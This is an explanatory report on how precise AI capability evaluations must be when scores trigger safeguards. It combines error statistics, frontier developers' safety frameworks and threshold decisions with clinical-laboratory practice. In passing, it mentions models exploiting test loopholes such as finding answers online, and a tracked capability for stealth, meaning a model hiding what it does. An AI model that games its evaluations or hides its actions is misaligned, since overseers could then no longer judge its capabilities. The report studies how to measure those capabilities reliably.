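# How precise an AI capability evaluation must be when its score triggers safeguards

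## What makes a score precise enough for a decision?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. A tester gives the model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and reports the share it completes correctly. AI developers use these scores, among other things, to decide when a model has become capable enough to need extra protection, such as tighter security or filters against misuse. The developer sets a threshold in advance, which is the level of capability (or the score that represents it) at which a safeguard must be in place, and then compares the model's result with it.

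Test results contain error, so a result close to the threshold can put a model on the wrong side. Medical laboratories have dealt with this problem for decades. A doctor may start treatment when a blood test passes a fixed value, so the laboratory has to know how much error the test can have before patients get the wrong treatment. Laboratories set a numerical limit on the error allowed for a test's intended use, called a performance specification. AI evaluation is well behind medical testing. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

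### A score is an estimate

Suppose a model completes 55 of 100 computer-security tasks. Those tasks represent a much larger set of possible tasks, and the model might have completed 51 or 60 of a different 100. It might also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The tester wants to know the true score, which is the average score the model would get over all relevant tasks and runs if testing fully drew out its abilities. Nobody can observe the true score directly, so the reported 55% is an estimate of it.

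Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, put most of this idea into formulas for language models. He treated the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions, and the true score as the model's average over that population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. A safeguard decision normally depends on generalized accuracy, since attackers will not keep to the questions in the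 benchmark.

A result can differ from the model's true score because of two kinds of error, imprecision and bias. Suppose the true score is 55%, and one tester runs the evaluation four times, each with a fresh set of 100 tasks, and gets 51%, 60%, 53% and 56%. This random scatter around the true score is imprecision. A second tester writes a confusing prompt and gives the model too little time, and gets 43%, 52%, 45% and 48%. These results are equally scattered, but their average is 47%, 8 points too low. This error in one direction is bias, and running more tasks does not remove it.

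The second tester's mistake is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and other effort a tester uses to draw out a model's full ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), lists weak elicitation among several sources of bias. Some of the others raise scores. A model may have seen the test questions in training (contamination), or it may exploit a loophole, such as finding the answers online.

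Testers usually report imprecision as a standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a result and the average of many such results. For pass-or-fail tasks, Miller gives the formula √(s(1−s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of independent tasks. A score of 0.55 on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. The formula does not account for bias, so both testers in the example would report a standard error of about 5 points.

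### The chance of landing on the wrong side

If the threshold is 50%, a model is misclassified when its measured score and its true score fall on opposite sides of it. In a missed crossing (a false negative), the model is above the threshold but the tester judges it to be below, which can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. In a false alarm (a false positive), the model is below the threshold but the tester judges it to have reached it, which costs money and delays a release.

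If the test has no bias, the probability of a misclassification is

Φ(−d/σ),

where d is the distance from the true score to the threshold and σ is the standard error. The symbol Φ (the Greek letter phi) stands for a standard function in statistics. If a tester could repeat an evaluation many times, the results would pile up in a bell-shaped curve centred on the true score. Some of that curve lies beyond the threshold. Dividing d by σ tells the tester how many standard errors away the threshold is, and Φ turns that number into the share of the curve on the far side. At a distance of one standard error the share is 16%, at two it is 2.3%, and at three about 0.1%.

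When the true score equals the threshold, the share is one half, and adding tasks does not change it. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives the same result for factories, where a customer approves a production process only if its measured quality index passes a fixed value.

If the threshold is 50%, a model with a true score of 55% is 5 points above it. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error is also about 5 points, so the model is one standard error above the threshold and the tester misses the crossing about 16% of the time. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, which puts the model two standard errors above the threshold and reduces the chance of a miss to about 2%. A model with a true score of 45% is equally far below the threshold, so it sets off a false alarm about 16% of the time on 100 tasks.

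These figures use a bell-curve approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars of this kind are usually much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The error is modest here. An exact calculation for 100 tasks gives a 13% chance of a miss if a score of exactly 50% counts as reaching the threshold, and 18% if it does not. The approximation gets worse for scores near 0% or 100%.

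Bias does more harm. The second tester's results centre on 47%, which is below the threshold, so that tester misses the crossing about 73% of the time with 100 tasks. With 400 tasks, the tester misses it about 89% of the time, because the extra tasks make the results cluster more tightly around 47%.

The formula starts from the true score, which the tester does not know, so it is useful for planning. It can show, for example, how often a test would miss a model whose true score was 55%. After the test, the tester has a measured score and wants to know how likely the true score is to be above the threshold. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to inspection by measurement that the International Organization of Legal Metrology republished from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), covers that case. The calculation has the same form, with the measured value in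 place of the true one. In one of its examples, a metal container must withstand a pressure of 490 kPa. The measured bursting strength is 509.7 kPa with a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa, which is 2.3 standard uncertainties above the limit, so the probability that the container met the requirement is 99%. By the same reasoning, a model that scores 45% with a standard error of 5 points has about a 16% chance of a true score above 50%. This holds only if the tester knew little about the model beforehand. If a slightly weaker version had already scored 60%, the chance would be a good deal higher.

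### Why related tasks and repeated runs count for less

All of these numbers hold only if the tasks are independent, and in many tests they are not. A reading test may have ten questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so the ten questions provide less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error that accounts for this grouping was 3.05 times the one that ignores it. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

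Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss, called the design effect. If a test has m tasks from each source, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike the results on tasks from one source are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the model always passes or fails them together. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well this works on real results. One benchmark he used, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school mathematics problems generated from templates, and ρ was about 0.74 for the model he tested. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. With 100 problems from 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% error bars stayed about as wide, so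 they contained the right score only about half the time.

With ten tasks per source and ρ at 0.74, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 tasks give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. Qiu measured a somewhat larger increase in spread than the formula implies, because his 100 templates made up much of a small pool and so varied unusually little between draws. Writing more variants of the same templates hardly helps. Qiu calculates that going from 5 to 10 problems per template would narrow the spread by only about 2%.

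Grouping does not always reduce precision this much. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ was typically below 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks picked at random from the whole set.

Running the same tasks again also makes a score more precise, but only up to a limit. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from using only a sample of the possible questions. Repeated runs average out only the prediction noise. If the sampled questions happen to be easy, the average score will stay too high however many times they are run. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks, from 0 to 100%. Running every task four times halves the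 variance, so 400 runs on 100 tasks are as precise as single runs on 200 independent tasks. Even unlimited runs would remove only two thirds of the variance, so 100 tasks can at most match the precision of 300 tasks run once.

The table applies these results to the model with a true score of 55% and the threshold of 50%. The rows with repeated runs assume Miller's spread of difficulty.

| Test | Standard error (points) | Chance of a missed crossing |
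|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, ten from each of 10 sources (ρ = 0.74) | 13.8 | 36% |
| 100 independent tasks | 5.0 | 16% |
| 100 independent tasks, four runs each | 3.5 | 8% |
| 100 independent tasks, unlimited runs | 2.9 | 4% |
| 400 independent tasks | 2.5 | 2% |

Repeated runs are still worthwhile, especially for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, running each setup ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model give the same output every time. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in agents' scores was noise between runs of the same configuration, and error bars were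 still wide after five runs of each. A single run therefore gives a noisy score even for the tasks in the test, before any allowance for the tasks it left out.

### Precise enough for what?

Whether a score is precise enough depends on the decision it will be used for. Suppose the threshold for safeguards is 50% and the score has a standard error of 5 points. That error is small enough to show that a model with a true score of 10% is far below the threshold. But a model with a true score of 55% will score below the threshold about one time in six, and whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of missing it.

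In measurement science, how precise a result must be depends on its intended use. JCGM defines *target measurement uncertainty* as an upper limit on uncertainty, "decided on the basis of the intended use of measurement results". The guide that OIML republished adds that a measurement used for a decision should give enough information to make it at an acceptable level of risk, and that the cost of reducing the uncertainty has to be weighed against the benefit. Recent guidance on AI evaluation also starts from purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to settle first why they are testing, because the reason affects everything from the choice of benchmark to the reporting of results. A draft that NIST released for comment in January 2026, with the announcement *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, begins with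 the objectives of the evaluation.

Medical decisions often depend on whether a result falls above or below a single value. Ćelap, Vukasović and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty*, tell Croatian laboratories to estimate uncertainty near the values at which doctors make decisions. Their example is HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar level over recent months. A result of 48 mmol/mol with an uncertainty of ±1 means that the true value lies between 47 and 49 with 95% probability. Doctors commonly diagnose diabetes from 48 upwards, so a difference of one unit can change this patient's diagnosis, but not that of a patient at 70.

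## How do AI developers use evaluation scores to trigger safeguards?

AI developers can rarely compare a score with a numerical threshold, as a doctor does when checking an HbA1c result against 48 mmol/mol. They describe most of their thresholds in words, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, so somebody has to judge whether the scores show that ability.

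A tester can calculate the chance of misclassifying a model only if the threshold is itself a score. If a developer instead requires safeguards once a model can significantly help a novice, the threshold has no fixed place on the test's scale, and nobody knows how far the model is from it. Running more tasks makes the score more precise but may not make the decision any easier. Developers often combine the two kinds of threshold. They set a number for an individual test, treat a result above it as a warning, and weigh the warning with other evidence.

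### What a crossing sets off

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company at first attached a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), to each level of capability. It committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company used evaluations to decide whether a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for release with its standard safeguards,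 ASL-2. A model past a threshold needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a table of capability thresholds and the safeguards the company plans for each. But Anthropic states in it that it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it argues how much risk its models still pose after safeguards. The first model it assessed this way was Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic now puts less emphasis on whether a model has passed particular thresholds and more on overall risk. This approach lets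 the company use evidence that does not fit a single test, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

One threshold in the policy contains numbers. Anthropic will regard AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported no sustained doubling of this kind.

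In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed with the company's decision that the next model had not met this threshold either. He cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If that factor measures the same thing as the policy's doubling, the estimate is just below the threshold and its range extends well above it. It may not, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, as Anthropic notes in the policy.

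OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from end to end.

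Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed analysis of how the developer has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The company is extending these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

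The same test result can lead to different decisions at different companies, even if the test has no error. DeepMind's cyber threshold is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where uplift means the extra help a model gives compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold concerns only what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0 of its policy, although it still tests for cyber skills and puts cyber safeguards on its general-access models.

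### Warning levels and safety margins

Evaluation scores contain error, and models keep improving between evaluations, so a developer may want to apply safeguards before a score reaches the threshold. The lower score that triggers safeguards is called the action limit, and the gap between it and the threshold is called the guard band.

DeepMind's alert thresholds have a similar purpose. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by GovAI staff, describes them as early warnings that a model may be approaching a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which are separate thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Reaching one triggers its own risk assessment and mitigation, in proportion to the smaller harm.

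Of the two Tracked Capability Levels so far, one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand its own circumstances and hide what it does. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the earlier action but describes both definitions as vague. For weapons, the tracked level and the critical level differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and the company does not explain the difference. For stealth, it is unclear which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached the tracked level. A tester could not work out from either definition how precise a score has to be.

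*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar proposal for biological risks. Developers would keep the main thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them. These levels would be based on which obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon.

An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold scaling buffer as a margin. A model judged to be below a threshold was supposed to stay below it even if the company scaled up training about six times. In an October 2024 entry on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer. Its techniques could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The company changed the policy that month to reflect this.

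The European Union asks for a safety margin without giving a number. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They also have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty about

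- the sources of risk, since a model may become more capable after the assessment
- the assessment, since testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, since people may find ways around them.

Only the second of these is error in the evaluation, so a developer could have a large margin and still need most of it for improvements in the model or failures of its safeguards. The code lets the developer decide how large the margin is. California's law on frontier AI, SB-53, also relies on developers' own documents. According to Anterola and colleagues, the law penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, so a company with a vague threshold is less likely to be penalised.

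### Three decisions at Anthropic

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was Anthropic's first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The threshold for these safeguards concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with a basic technical background. In one trial in the system card, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 points. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

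Under this approach, Anthropic applies safeguards when in doubt. A noisy test makes it harder to show that a model is far below the threshold, so imprecision mostly causes false alarms. If Anthropic had required proof that a model had crossed the threshold before applying safeguards, the same imprecision would mostly have caused it to miss crossings.

Another Anthropic threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like".

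Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so they could no longer distinguish a model below the threshold from one above it. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. More tasks of the same kind would not have helped, because the remaining question was what a near-perfect score meant. Anthropic had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had judged that the model did not cross the threshold, which reduced the harm a mistaken judgement could do.

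The third decision concerns Anthropic's current models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity for vetted users. Anthropic compared the model with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but judges that it has not reached CB-2.

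For CB-1, Anthropic sets a cutoff score for each automated test and considers results above it notable. The cutoff is 0.80 on two long virology tasks, in which the model plans how to obtain a dangerous virus from start to finish. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, the cutoff is the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Another test measures whether the model can design DNA that gets past DNA manufacturers' screening. To raise even a low level of concern, the model had to meet five criteria for all ten viruses, and it met them for one. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically.

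Small changes in how Anthropic runs a test can move a score by several hundredths. After Anthropic updated the multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for CB-1, and they don't change the result because both models still score well above the experts' average of 0.221. But a shift of that size on the first long virology task could easily have lowered the score from 0.81 to below 0.80.

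The exact score mattered little in this case. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, but it had already treated earlier models as passing it and had the safeguards in place, so a false alarm would do little harm.

The CB-2 decision relied much more on judgement. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. None of them gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

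In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With so few teams, the exercise could easily have missed a real difference, so it at most tentatively suggests that the model makes up for missing expertise, which is what CB-2 is about.

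Anthropic based its conclusion largely on weaknesses the experts had noticed, such as a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, also points out the dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work. In June, Anthropic had called its CB-2 decision on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It applied expanded biology safeguards to both models anyway. As with Opus 4, the safeguards came before anyone had established that the model had crossed the threshold.

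Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. In one of the exercises, no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Nobody can calculate how precise the ratings need to be until Anthropic gives that number.

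A score can also fall within a threshold's range without showing whether the model has reached the threshold. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic must have known about the simulated targets before the test and could have decided then what a high score would mean.

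### Two successes in ten attempts

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that depends directly on a model's score on TLO, a simulated company network that an AI agent has to attack in 32 steps. At the lowest of their proposed levels, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The test set-up, number of attempts and budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) would be fixed in advance.

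The table lists results for several models. Its last column gives exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which show the range of true success rates that reasonably fit each result.

| Model | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, first report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
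| Mythos Preview, later evaluation | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Ten attempts each are too few to tell whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, is better. Going by the later evaluation, Mythos Preview succeeded three times as often as GPT-5.5, but the two intervals overlap between 26% and 56%. If the models had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 17% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Chance could also explain why Mythos Preview went from three successes to six. The paper reports that both models completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the same test.

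Under the proposed rule, a developer would have to act when the lower end of the exact interval is above zero. The results meet this condition for both models, since they show that each sometimes succeeds. Anterola and colleagues use the interval so that the decision does not depend on "a single noisy draw". But one success puts the lower end above zero, whatever the number of attempts, so the rule is the same as acting on any success, including a lucky one.

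False alarms are not much of a concern, since a model that can never complete the attack will never trigger the rule. The rule is more likely to miss a model that can complete it. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten attempts, and at a true rate of 5% the chance is 60%. Either model could be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to try far more than ten times. The paper gives the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but there were too few attempts to show that.

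The rule also gets stricter as the number of attempts grows. A model with a true rate of 1% would have about a 10% chance of triggering it in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A developer that wanted to avoid new safeguards could run fewer attempts, which is a good reason to fix the number beforehand, as the authors propose.

Anterola and colleagues defend the simple boundary, arguing that a specific rate, such as 5%, would be easier to dispute. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, so they regard the first success as a real change in capability, whatever the estimates of harm turn out to be. They add that the first successes came when OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had each identified a meaningful threshold. But OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, and that model failed all ten attempts.

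The fixed token budget may bias the results. Anterola and colleagues cite research in which performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, and repeating the test at the same budget would not reveal this. An attacker with a larger token budget than the tester may get better results from the same model.

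## How do clinical laboratories decide how good a test must be?

Anthropic's cutoff of 0.80 on its virology tasks doesn't specify how much error the score may contain. Clinical laboratories set a separate limit on error, called the performance specification, and have argued since the 1960s about how to set it.

*Outcome-based analytical performance specifications* (Horvath, Bell and colleagues, 2024) describes a specification as how good a test has to be to do more good than harm to the patient. A specification usually has one limit for bias and one for imprecision. Laboratories express imprecision as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. If repeated measurements of one blood sample average 100 units with a standard deviation of 2, the CV is 2%.

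Laboratories use specifications when they choose an instrument and when they check it from day to day. Manufacturers design tests to meet these specifications. Organisers of external quality assessment send the same sample to many laboratories, compare the results, and use specifications to decide which laboratories pass. Without a specification, a laboratory can tell which of two instruments is better but not whether either is good enough.

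Early proposals for how much error to allow in a test had little in common. A 1963 proposal set the limit at a quarter of the reference interval, the range that contains most healthy people's results. A 1968 proposal relied on doctors' opinions, and one from 1970 on how much a substance naturally varies in the body. By the late 1990s, laboratories had many recommendations but no agreed way to choose among them.

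### From Stockholm to Milan

In April 1999 more than 100 specialists from 27 countries met in Stockholm and agreed on a ranking. Westgard QC's *1999 Stockholm Consensus Statement* (1999) lists five sources for a specification, from best to worst:

1. the effect of a test's performance on patients' health in a specific clinical setting
2. its effect on clinical decisions in general, judged from biological variation or from doctors' opinions
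3. published recommendations from expert groups
4. goals set by regulators or by organisers of external quality assessment
5. the current state of the art.

A laboratory was supposed to use the highest available source that suited its purpose. The third and fourth sources differ from the others because they identify who set a specification rather than how they set it. Jones, Bell and colleagues point out in *Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications* that expert recommendations always rest, directly or indirectly, on outcomes, biological variation or the state of the art.

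The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) revisited the question at a conference in Milan in November 2014. *Defining analytical performance specifications* (Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues, 2015), the resulting consensus statement, replaced the five levels with three models. Model 1 is based on clinical outcomes, Model 2 on biological variation and Model 3 on the state of the art. The statement also recommends that anyone who proposes a specification explain the reasoning behind it and give the source and quality of the evidence.

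It is not entirely clear whether the three models form a ranking. Sandberg and colleagues call them a simplified hierarchy and prefer Models 1 and 2. Panteghini, Ceriotti and colleagues write in *Strategies to define performance specifications in laboratory medicine* that the models follow different principles and do not necessarily form a hierarchy. They think the important change since Stockholm is that laboratories now look first at the substance they are measuring and its clinical use, because some models suit certain substances better than others.

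### Model 1: the effect on patients

Researchers can apply Model 1 in two ways. In a direct study (Model 1a), they would compare the health of patients whose doctors used either a more precise or a less precise version of a test. Ideally this would be a randomised trial, but according to Horvath and colleagues no such trials are available yet. In an indirect study (Model 1b), researchers estimate, usually by simulation, how often test errors would change a diagnosis or treatment.

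The test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, illustrates the kind of result Model 1 can produce. Ceriotti, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues write in *Criteria for assigning laboratory measurands to models for analytical performance specifications* (2017) that doctors misclassify fewer than 1% of patients if the test has no bias and its CV at the decision limit is below 10%.

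Model 1 has the advantage of addressing outcomes that matter to patients and society. But it works only where the links from test to decision and from decision to outcome are straightforward and strong, and often they aren't. Doctors consider a result together with other information about the patient, and they give less weight to a borderline result than to a very abnormal one. A simulation that treats every result on the wrong side of the limit as a wrong decision therefore probably exaggerates the harm, as Horvath and colleagues observe.

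The answers also depend on the method and the patients studied. Horvath and colleagues reviewed 18 papers with specifications for HbA1c, the test for diabetes. Eight used Model 1b, and the CVs they allowed ranged from 2% to 9%. The 9% came from a survey that asked general practitioners in six countries how large a change in HbA1c would lead them to change a patient's treatment. The doctors accepted much less error when HbA1c was rising, and the patient was getting worse, than when it was falling, so their preference cannot be stated as a single figure for allowable error.

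### Model 2: the body's own variation

A person's blood changes from day to day. Fraser's *Biological Variation Data for setting Quality Specifications* gives measurements from healthy people on six days. Creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to check the kidneys, stayed between 80 and 86 µmol/L in one person and between 138 and 146 in another. Its within-person variation is therefore small and its between-person variation is large. Iron ranged from 8 to 22 µmol/L in one person and from 10 to 25 in another, so each person's level varied more from day to day than the two people's averages differed.

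Under Model 2, laboratories keep a test's own error small compared with this natural variation. For desirable quality, the rule for imprecision is

CV of the test ≤ 0.5 × within-person CV.

Independent sources of scatter combine as squares. If the within-person CV is 1 unit and the test's CV is half a unit, the results a doctor sees have a CV of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, so the test adds about 12% to the within-person scatter. Even a perfect instrument would remove only that 12%, so a more precise test would hardly help a doctor who is following a patient over time. The rule gives very different limits for different substances. In *Combination of analytical quality specifications based on biological within- and between-subject variation*, Hyltoft Petersen, Fraser and colleagues list an allowable CV of about 1% for calcium, which the body controls closely, and 12% for the enzyme creatine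 kinase.

For bias, the rule also takes account of differences between people:

bias ≤ 0.25 × √(within-person CV² + between-person CV²).

The square root is the spread of results across a healthy population. Laboratories usually set the reference interval so that 2.5% of healthy people fall above it and 2.5% below, which puts each limit 1.96 standard deviations from the average. An upward bias of a quarter of a standard deviation raises everybody's result, so the upper limit is only 1.71 standard deviations above the new average. The share of healthy people above the upper limit rises from 2.5% to Φ(−1.71), or 4.4%, and the share below the lower limit falls to 1.4%. A laboratory that follows the rule therefore accepts up to 19 extra false alarms per 1,000 healthy people at one limit.

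The figure of a quarter comes from sample size. A laboratory that works out its own reference interval should test at least 120 healthy people. With 120 people, chance alone makes each limit of the interval uncertain by about plus or minus a quarter of the population's standard deviation, at 90% confidence. In 1988 Gowans and colleagues proposed that laboratories in one region share a reference interval, and they set the maximum bias for each laboratory equal to this uncertainty. Hyltoft Petersen and colleagues explain that a laboratory within this maximum does as well with the shared interval as it would with its own. The 4.4% figure therefore comes from sample size, not from an estimate of how much a false alarm harms a patient.

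The factor of a half in the imprecision rule has even less justification. In *Analytical performance specifications based on biological variation data*, Sandberg, Coskun and colleagues (2024) call the accepted 12% arbitrary and suggest that people may have chosen 0.5 because it is a "nice and easy" number. They also think the bias rule may fit Model 1b better than Model 2, because it relies on an expert opinion about how many healthy people a laboratory may flag.

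Besides the desirable level of quality, Fraser describes an optimum level for tests that easily meet the desirable limits and a minimum level for tests that cannot meet them with current technology. The last two columns of the table apply the rules to calcium, using a within-person CV of 1.8% and a between-person CV of 2.7% from the EFLM's database.

| Level | Test's CV, as a share of within-person CV | Scatter added | Bias, as a share of combined variation | Healthy people flagged at the nearer limit | Calcium: allowable CV | Calcium: allowable bias |
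|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 0.25 | 3% | 0.125 | 3.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Desirable | 0.50 | 12% | 0.250 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Minimum | 0.75 | 25% | 0.375 | 5.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

A laboratory cannot use the full allowances for bias and imprecision at the same time. Gowans and colleagues assumed almost no imprecision when they derived the bias limit, but imprecision also pushes healthy people's results outside the reference limits. If a calcium test has a CV of 0.9%, their full formula allows a bias of only about 0.6%, not 0.8%.

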